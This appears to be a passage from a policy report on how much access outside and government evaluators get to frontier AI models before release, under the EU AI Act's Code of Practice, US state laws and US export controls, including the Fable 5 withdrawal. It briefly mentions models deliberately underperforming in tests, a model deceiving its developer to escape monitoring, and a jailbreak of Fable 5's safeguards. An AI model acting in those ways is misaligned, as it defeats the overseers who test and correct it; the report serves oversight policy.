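The final text mentions 20 business days twice, both times as an example. Testing teams must have time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests, as appropriate for the risk and the method. The text gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A developer that can't find an outside evaluator must show that it searched early, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days".

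Developers must therefore give evaluators adequate time. A developer that gives ten days hasn't necessarily broken its promise, but it would need a good reason, because the Code's usual period is longer. Rerunning an automated quiz that the evaluator has already used on five earlier models might justify the shorter period, but having already announced a launch date would not.

Giving exactly 20 days, as in the example, might not be enough for some tests. A trial in which volunteers with and without the model attempt laboratory tasks can easily take longer than four weeks. For such a trial, a developer couldn't rely on the 20-day figure alone to show that it had allowed enough time.

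The 20 business days cover designing and analysing tests as well as running them, so an evaluator may have the model for only part of that time. For example, an evaluator could spend eight days preparing before the model arrives, eight using it and four writing up the results. The text also supports counting the 20 days from the first day of access, and critics could fairly argue that developers should do so because evaluators often can't design good tests until they have seen what a model does.

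The 20-day figure is only an example, but it still favours testers more than the 30-day maximum in the American executive order, because a developer that wants to give them less time has to explain why.

### Which version, and how deep

The Code doesn't specify which checkpoint evaluators must receive. "Model" in the chapter usually means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A developer that had outsiders test only an early, weaker checkpoint would struggle to claim it had assessed "the model". But a developer could give evaluators a late checkpoint and keep training for another week, as long as it could show that the results still applied.

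Adequate access includes, "as appropriate", the model's reasoning text, activations, gradients and raw scores for each possible next word. It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". A developer without one doesn't have to build it for the evaluators, but would still have to offer its least restricted version.

The Code's glossary limits "as appropriate" to what is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. If an evaluator needs a model's reasoning text to tell whether the model is deliberately underperforming, the developer can't withhold that text merely because sharing it would be awkward. But the developer makes the first decision about what is necessary, and it may weigh the security risks of deeper access. It must also run background checks on contractors who might handle unreleased weights, which could use up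 some of the testing time if it starts them late.

The Code also requires testers to at least match the skill of the criminals or other attackers they are worried about, and to test the model with tools like those its customers will have. This could require deeper access in some cases. For example, if a company plans to publish a model's weights, attackers will be able to retrain it, so testers who can only send prompts would not meet the standard.

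The terms on access after release are more definite. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning text if available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible disclosure, and they normally may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. These publication terms are better than any known for the US institute, but they apply only after the model is released.

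### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions. The first is for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which a developer compares with an earlier "safe reference model". For each risk, it must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick tests, though the developer may ignore small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
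- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code was published or one that has since been through the full process. The developer must also know the model well, so in practice it is usually one of the developer's own models or an open one.

This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model, since a month of outside testing would probably reveal little. Its weak point is that it allows small increases. An exempt model that has completed the rest of the process can seemingly serve as the reference for the next one. A company could then release several models in a row, each slightly better at hacking than the last, without any outside testing. The AI Office could object that the increases had become material, but it would have to notice the pattern across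 several reports.

The second exception covers a developer that searches early, promptly notifies the evaluators it finds, and still fails to appoint a qualified one. It may then go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This is reasonable because few organisations can test for nuclear or biological risks, and they may all be busy. But a developer could abuse the exception by offering terms so poor that every qualified evaluator turns it down. It would have to justify using the exception in its report to the AI Office, which could then ask to see the offers.

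### What the AI Office receives, and when

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office therefore first learns of a model during development, but the notification doesn't give it access to the model.

Signatories must then give the Office two documents. The first is the safety framework, which describes how the company assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The company must approve it within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, and send it to the Office within five business days of approval. If a company notifies late and uses all the time allowed, the Office could receive the framework only a week before release.

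The second is the model report, which is due by the time the company places the model on the market. It contains the test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a description of the access and resources those evaluators had. The AI Office should therefore learn whether an evaluator had four days or four weeks to test the model. Governments that rely on voluntary arrangements often can't find this out about testers other than their own.

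But the Office may learn this too late to affect the launch. It can receive the report on release day, and a company acting in good faith can delay the report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim one first. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to describe outside evaluators' access.

A company normally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also update a report when something seriously undermines the company's reasons for considering the model acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company has to finish a new assessment before it releases the change.

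### A signatory's release, step by step

Suppose a signatory plans to release a new flagship model in the EU on Monday 4 October 2027. It could follow the Code by keeping to this schedule, which ignores public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 June | The developer realises that the model will be among the most advanced and notifies the Commission |
| 28 June to 23 July | It holds a public call for outside evaluators, open for 20 business days |
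| 5 July | Last day to approve the safety framework |
| 12 July | Last day to give the framework to the AI Office, if the developer approved it on 5 July |
| 30 August to 24 September | Outside evaluators test the model for 20 business days |
| 27 September to 1 October | The developer studies the results and decides whether the risks are acceptable |
| 4 October | The developer releases the model and owes the model report |
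| 25 October | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepts a delay |

The developer could skip the public call by inviting an evaluator it already knows. It could also start the outside tests on 20 September instead of 30 August, leaving five business days for them. It would then have to justify five days as adequate, but the AI Office might not see the details until 25 October, three weeks after the public started using the model.

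Now suppose that the developer trains the model further on 22 September, and its hacking ability improves. The developer has to take the improvement into account before release. It can keep any results that still hold, so it might repeat the hacking tests but not the biological ones. The Code doesn't give the evaluators another 20 days. The developer doesn't have to show them the changed version if it can argue that its own staff's tests and the earlier outside tests are enough.

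If the tests show that the risks are unacceptable, the developer must not release the model until it has fixed the problem and reassessed the model's risks. As under the Seoul commitments, the developer applies criteria it wrote itself, but here a regulator reads the criteria and the developer's reasoning, and can challenge both.

### The Commission's own right to test

The Commission has powers under the Act that don't depend on the Code, so they apply to Meta as much as to OpenAI. Article 91 lets it request documents and other information from providers. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can use Article 92 if the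 information it has gathered is insufficient.

The European Commission set out the details in its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation of 20 July that took effect on 10 August. Access can include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Officials can ask for all the access the company's own staff have, and more. They can set minimum speeds, which would address rate limits like those xAI imposed on outside testers. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't see what they are testing.

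| | Outside evaluators under the Code | Commission evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers | The developer | The Commission |
| When it happens | Before each EU release, with two exceptions | When the Commission decides to request access |
| Length of testing | Adequate, with 20 business days as an example | No minimum |
| Deepest access mentioned | Activations, gradients and versions with fewer safeguards | Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure |

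On paper, this is deeper access than any of the American or British arrangements provide for. The Commission's decision must state a deadline for the company to open up the model, but the regulation doesn't fix how long testing then lasts. Officials could ask for three months, but they have no set period to rely on if a company argues that two weeks would be proportionate. The regulation does guarantee developers at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

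Experts who work for the Commission face stricter checks than those developers hire. The Commission considers whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible safeguard against conflicts of interest, but it could count against some of the most experienced testers, who learned by working with developers.

### Can the Commission test an unreleased model?

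Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release", but the rules are less clear on whether it can.

A developer could argue that the Act applies only once a model is on the market. The scope clause, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". On this view, a company isn't the provider of a model it hasn't yet released in the EU, even if it sells older models there.

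The Commission could reply that providers have duties before release, including notifying the Commission while they are still developing a model. Officials could hardly check compliance in time if they had to wait for the launch. The July regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures "in particular" to prevent a company from making a model available on the market, if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. This suggests a power to act before release, but it isn't conclusive. A company makes a model available for as long as it supplies the model, so the Commission could use the same measure on one already on the market.

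The Commission seems to have the better argument against a company that has notified it of a model and is about to release it. A developer with enough money at stake could still take the question to court, and the court might disagree with the Commission.

Even if the Commission won, it wouldn't get the kind of routine access that the UK institute seeks. It describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough. If it held discussions, then requested information, and only then demanded the model, a company could easily launch in the meantime. Interim measures could stop the launch, but they require urgency and evidence of a breach, and a tester who only wanted more time wouldn't have either.

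### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act, failing to answer an information request and obstructing an evaluation. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose one. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

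To fine a signatory that gave evaluators too little time, the Commission would have to show that the company's assessment was so poor that it breached the Act, because breaking the Code does not itself carry a fine. That is harder than proving that a company ignored a fixed time requirement, especially while the Code gives 20 days only as an example.

Some models have longer to comply. Those already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to EUbusiness.

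The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the news site Euractiv had already reported them on the 26th. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had asked developers how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked how they protect models from theft and monitor them after release. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

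Virkkunen didn't name the developers that received the safety questions. She said the Commission hadn't contacted every developer because it had already been in close discussions with some. If a company received no questions, the Commission could therefore have been satisfied with it or still been talking to it informally.

It is a little unclear how binding these first requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding and warns of fines for ignoring them. Euractiv also reported that companies must answer, but said the Commission repeats an unanswered request before a fine becomes possible. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is consistent with a mild first step. A company that ignored the first letter would probably get a second one before a fine.

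By early December 2026, there was no public report of a Commission evaluation under Article 92 or a fine under Article 101. The Office had been preparing to use both. It had appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing. It had also opened a secure channel for people who work with providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee could use the channel to report, for example, that outside testers had received the wrong version of a model.

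The developers' answers to the August questions are not public either. They could give the Commission the first broad comparison of how much access companies allow outside evaluators. The Commission could publish ranges, such as the shortest and longest testing periods, without identifying any company or unreleased product.

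## Do US state laws require access before release?

California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest AI developers, but none requires them to give a government evaluator a model before release. None sets a minimum testing period or specifies which checkpoint to test. Their laws require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report dangerous incidents to the state. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of whether the developer has followed the law. In September 2026, California added two laws on organisations that check AI systems, but developers don't have to hire these organisations.

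It's easy to confuse four duties that a state could impose:

- Publishing a safety framework: the company posts a document on how it finds and reduces severe risks.
- Reporting to a state office: the company sends officials written accounts of incidents or risk assessments.
- Undergoing an independent audit: an outsider checks whether the company has done what the law requires.
- Giving a government evaluator the model: officials test it themselves.

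DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the first state law to require "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, more accurately describe these as audits of developers' compliance.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | In stages up to 2029 |
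| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer reports to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Nobody |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Only if the developer wants one |
| Model for a government evaluator | No | No | No | No |
| Minimum testing period | None | None | None | None |
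| Highest fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None for declining an audit |

### From SB 1047 to the present laws

California nearly adopted stricter rules in 2024 through SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause a disaster, such as a mass-casualty attack, before offering it for commercial or public use. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. They would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests and, from 2026, hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. The bill would have given the attorney general access to documents such as the auditor's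 report, but no right to test a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. An analysis by the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch", with transparency as the main tool.

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's provisions on a published safety document, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the audit requirement. It also weakens the duty to test by requiring a developer to publish and follow its own plan for assessing risks.

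New York's lawmakers also gave up an audit. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final act leaves out the third-party audit that earlier drafts contained, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Illinois then brought the audit back in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.)

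### Which developers the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue. McGuireWoods (2025) gives these figures for California's SB 53, and they also appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

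The revenue test leaves a gap for developers with large investments but little revenue. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors and trains the most capable model in the world, but had revenue of only $100 million last year. New York and Illinois would require it to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and to report serious incidents. It wouldn't have to provide a safety framework, an audit or a statement about outside testing.

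### What developers publish about outside tests

New York and Illinois require a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires frameworks to address third-party evaluations, according to McGuireWoods.

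The developer has to explain its policy on outside evaluators, but the policy could be to use none. The states differ slightly in how much it must explain. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows that California requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, and Illinois uses the same word. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" each topic. Writing "we use outside evaluators where we think it useful" might satisfy California, but New York could reasonably ask for more. Signatories to the EU Code, by contrast, promise to have outside evaluators test each new model, with two exceptions.

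The second document is a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model. In New York and Illinois, large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A regulator could reasonably interpret "extent" to include how many days the evaluators had and which version they tested, and ask for both. But the company has to provide only a summary, and it could argue that naming two outside testers is enough.

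The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can post it at launch. If it does, nobody outside the company can read about a rushed test and object before the model is available.

Both states define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so a release to selected partners counts even if the public doesn't have access yet. Sharing a model mainly so that someone can evaluate it doesn't count. A developer can therefore give the US institute an unreleased model without having to publish anything, so it can't use a publication requirement as an excuse for refusing. A company that presented an early commercial release as an evaluation programme would have to show that evaluation was the primary purpose, which would be hard if customers were using the model for their ordinary work.

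The reports should at least be honest, because developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed three weeks of outside testing when the evaluators had three days would be taking a legal risk. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which would help researchers compare testing across companies.

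### Promises that a state can enforce

A large developer can be fined if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The phrase appears in all three laws, including the Californian penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2025). This penalty is the closest state law comes to guaranteeing a minimum window for testing. If a company's framework promises outside evaluators 20 business days with the final version of every flagship model, and the company gives them five, it has broken its framework and the attorney general can take it to court.

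A government tester could benefit in the same way. If a company promised in its framework to give the US institute a version with reduced safeguards a month before each release, a state could fine the company for breaking that promise, even though the institute probably couldn't enforce it.

However, this gives companies a reason to avoid such exact promises. A sensible lawyer would advise replacing "20 business days" with "sufficient time", because the vaguer promise is much harder to break. The laws may therefore make precise promises more valuable to evaluators but less common.

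Companies can also change their frameworks. In New York and Illinois, a developer has 30 days after making a material change to publish it and the reasons for it. It could drop the 20-day promise on 1 March, release a model on 5 March after a short test, and publish the new framework on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the version on the website was still binding on 5 March, since developers must both publish their framework and comply with it. The company would reply that the 30-day period would be pointless if it couldn't use the new version until it was published. The attorney general's reading seems to me to fit the laws' purpose better, but the wording could also support the company's.

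The fines are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, while a 3% fine under the EU AI Act would be $600 million. A company facing a costly delay might prefer to pay the fine, though it would have to explain publicly why it had broken its own safety rules.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties in New York and Illinois. An evaluator whose test a company cut short could complain to the state but couldn't sue the company under either act.

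### What state offices receive

State officials may learn something about a model before its release, because large developers must send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In New York and Illinois, the summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. California's SB 53 also requires developers to send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025).

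The three months between summaries is about twice as long as the six weeks that Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before partners got it on 7 April 2026. If a developer with the same timing owed summaries at the end of March and June, officials could hear about the model a week before partners received it. If summaries were due at the end of January and April, officials would hear about the model roughly three weeks after partners received it. In either case, they would get only a written summary, and only if the company had made an assessment.

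Incident reports are due sooner. In New York and Illinois, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some of these incidents could happen before release. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. The states' reporting forms cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Officials couldn't use this information to check whether the model would do the same thing again.

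New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contact people, and officials don't examine the model before accepting it.

New York's office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, and this power could improve public knowledge of testing. For example, the office could plausibly require every transparency report to state when each evaluator's access began and ended, which checkpoint they used and whether they had a version with reduced safeguards. Because the power concerns information, it would be a poor basis for demanding access to the model itself.

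### What the Illinois auditors examine

In Illinois, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year for an "independent audit of compliance", starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the same section of the act, including those on the framework, transparency reports and summaries for the state. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail.

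This kind of audit can miss a dangerous model. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test for biological risk before release and to delay the launch if the results cross a set threshold. The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests and applied the threshold. If the threshold was far too high, the company could pass the audit and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

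The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted copies of what the company published. The act doesn't mention access to a model or checkpoint, or set a number of days. An auditor could argue that access to a model is sometimes necessary. If a company claims in its framework that a filter blocks certain dangerous requests, the obvious way to check is to send some. The company could reply that "materials" means records, since the act goes on to discuss redactions, note-taking and copying, and so its test logs are enough. The company's reading is probably better in most cases, because an auditor can usually establish compliance from records. The auditor's case is stronger where the records are missing or contradict each other.

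The company may also make the auditor read documents on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but they slow the work, and the act doesn't require the company to allow extra time.

The audit also does not have to happen before a release. If an auditor finishes in January 2028 and the company launches a new model in March, the next audit might not cover that launch until January 2029, ten months after customers started using the model. The audit could still help with later models. If an auditor found that the company had repeatedly given outside evaluators less time than it promised in its framework, the auditor would have to describe this if the deviation was material, and could recommend a fix.

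To keep the audit independent, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor used a model or only read documents. A company that doesn't have the audit done faces the same fines as it would for breaching its other main duties.

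### California's rules for auditors and verifiers

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing them.

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire one of the new organisations or undergo an audit as a condition of deploying a model. A press release from Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Some reports made the law sound like a testing requirement. Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reproduced on his website, described the organisations as able to test frontier models "before release", which they can do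 if a developer invites them.

The text also puts little emphasis on unreleased models. It directs the agency to consider how well an organisation can assess a system or model "in operation". That could include a model that only the company's staff use, but the phrase more naturally describes a released product.

Developers still have some reason to take part. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company could use a thorough pre-release test to argue that it had been careful. But a court might give little weight to an audit if the company gave the auditors only two days or withheld the version with reduced safeguards.

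Independence may be harder to arrange than the law suggests, because testing frontier models uses a lot of computing power. The same article reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face. SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that needs hundreds of thousands of dollars in credits could still run out before finishing, and the law doesn't oblige the developer to supply more.

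AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The registry is due by 1 January 2029, according to the bill summary on CalMatters, and from that date unregistered people can't sell or conduct the audits the bill covers. People will also be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. This might make audits more trustworthy, but registration doesn't give an auditor the right to access a model.

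### What federal preemption would change

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do that.

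States kept passing laws after that order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois and California followed with their own laws in 2026. When Newsom signed SB 813, McNerney said California was acting because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

The usual argument for preemption is that developers shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three frontier laws "substantially harmonized" and says they already amount to a national standard in practice. The second view seems more accurate for these laws, since a company can use much the same framework and transparency report in all three states. Illinois's audit is the main extra burden. The patchwork argument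 is stronger for state AI laws in general, which cover many other subjects.

If Congress overrode all of these laws without replacing them, government testers would keep the access they have now. The US institute gets its models through federal agreements, and the June 2026 executive order has its own voluntary scheme. The losses would mostly be of information and enforcement:

- Large developers could stop publishing how far outsiders had tested each model.
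- States could no longer fine a developer for breaking the testing promises in its own framework.
- Illinois would lose its audits, possibly before the first one.
- State officials would stop receiving incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use.

The first loss would matter most for companies with few other commitments, such as Meta. If Meta's models exceed the computing threshold, as its newest ones probably do, state law is one of the few things that require it to disclose anything about outside testing.

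New York and Illinois could both accept federal rules in place of their own. New York may let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule required equivalent incident reports and independent audits. The White House Accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary, though a company could hire the same auditor under the Accord and the Illinois act.

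A federal law could also go further than the states and require testing before release. But if Congress broadly banned state AI laws without requiring testing itself, access would remain voluntary at the federal level and no state could make it compulsory. A state with a legal right to test models would also need people able to test them. California or New York could hire those people or pay an outside evaluator, but they could require testing only if Congress had left them the power to demand access to the models.

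## What can a government do if a developer refuses?

No US law clearly entitles the government to test a model that its developer hasn't released, whereas the European Commission can demand access and fine a company that obstructs it. The US government can still pressure developers, and did so twice in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit one of its models to a small group of customers. Several bills in Congress would make testing mandatory, but none had become law by early December 2026.

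| Lever | Before a model's release | After its release |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Could delay a launch until the developer agrees to tests, but don't oblige it to hand over the model | Can cut off foreign users, and in practice everyone |
| Defense Production Act | Has required developers to report test results; nobody has settled whether it could require access to a model | Could require further reports |
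| Procurement | A contract could guarantee early access, if the developer wants to sell to the government | Agencies can stop buying |
| Supply-chain designation | No direct effect | Keeps the company's products out of defence work |

### Export controls and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

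Anthropic hadn't refused to let the government test Fable 5. In the weeks before launch, US officials, the UK institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had also told the government about the planned release several times without hearing any objection.

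On the night of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to say its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

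Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect immediately. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

The letter's legal basis was unusual. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered foreigners from every country, and Commerce didn't specify which military-intelligence uses it meant.

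The main legal question is whether a company exports a model when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as an export, because that person could then run the model. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign rival with enough of the answers can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

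The Harvard essay finds that reply weak. Experts can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce's authority is at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be a controlled technology. That argument supports blocking dangerous answers better than blocking every foreigner. The House of Representatives also seems to have seen a gap in the law, since it passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

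The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. The company stood to benefit from that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted.

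Much of the criticism was about the process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter because the rules didn't require it, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk, and he pointed to the US institute as the office that does such work. Transformer reported, however, that the institute had played only a peripheral part.

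Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already sent a letter on 18 June asking for the evidence and criteria behind the decision, and asking whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly, because a public rulemaking takes months and hackers could have used the jailbreak in the meantime. But this doesn't explain why officials told Anthropic so little about their concern, when a clear explanation would have made a quick fix more likely. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed the company, saying it was overconfident and dismissed the flaw as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

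Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the US institute tested it. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

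The episode did lead Anthropic to promise the government broader access. The company said it would give officials "expanded early access" to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also offered staff and computing power for the tests, but didn't promise a specific number of days for them.

### Using export controls before a launch

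Suppose a developer refuses to let the government test a model it plans to release in ten days. The Commerce Department could require the developer to get a licence before giving foreign users and staff access to the model, then offer to drop the requirement once officials had tested it. The developer might well agree, because losing its foreign engineers and customers could hurt it more than a few weeks' delay.

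But the licence requirement wouldn't itself give an evaluator access. A developer might still launch to Americans on schedule if it could verify users' nationality, and any developer could challenge the letter in court. The government would also have to know about the model in time.

Export controls are therefore useful mainly as a threat, and Kessler made the threat fairly openly. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". He said the bureau could use them to limit the spread of models if companies didn't follow the route in the June executive order. The threat may persuade a developer to offer some access, but it gives the developer little idea of how much would be enough.

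### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

The government asked OpenAI to limit a release but did not order it to. On 26 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a "small group of trusted partners". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the government had requested this limit and knew who the partners were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 partners, all approved by the government.

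TechSpot (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office had raised concerns about the model. The administration wanted intelligence agencies to find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

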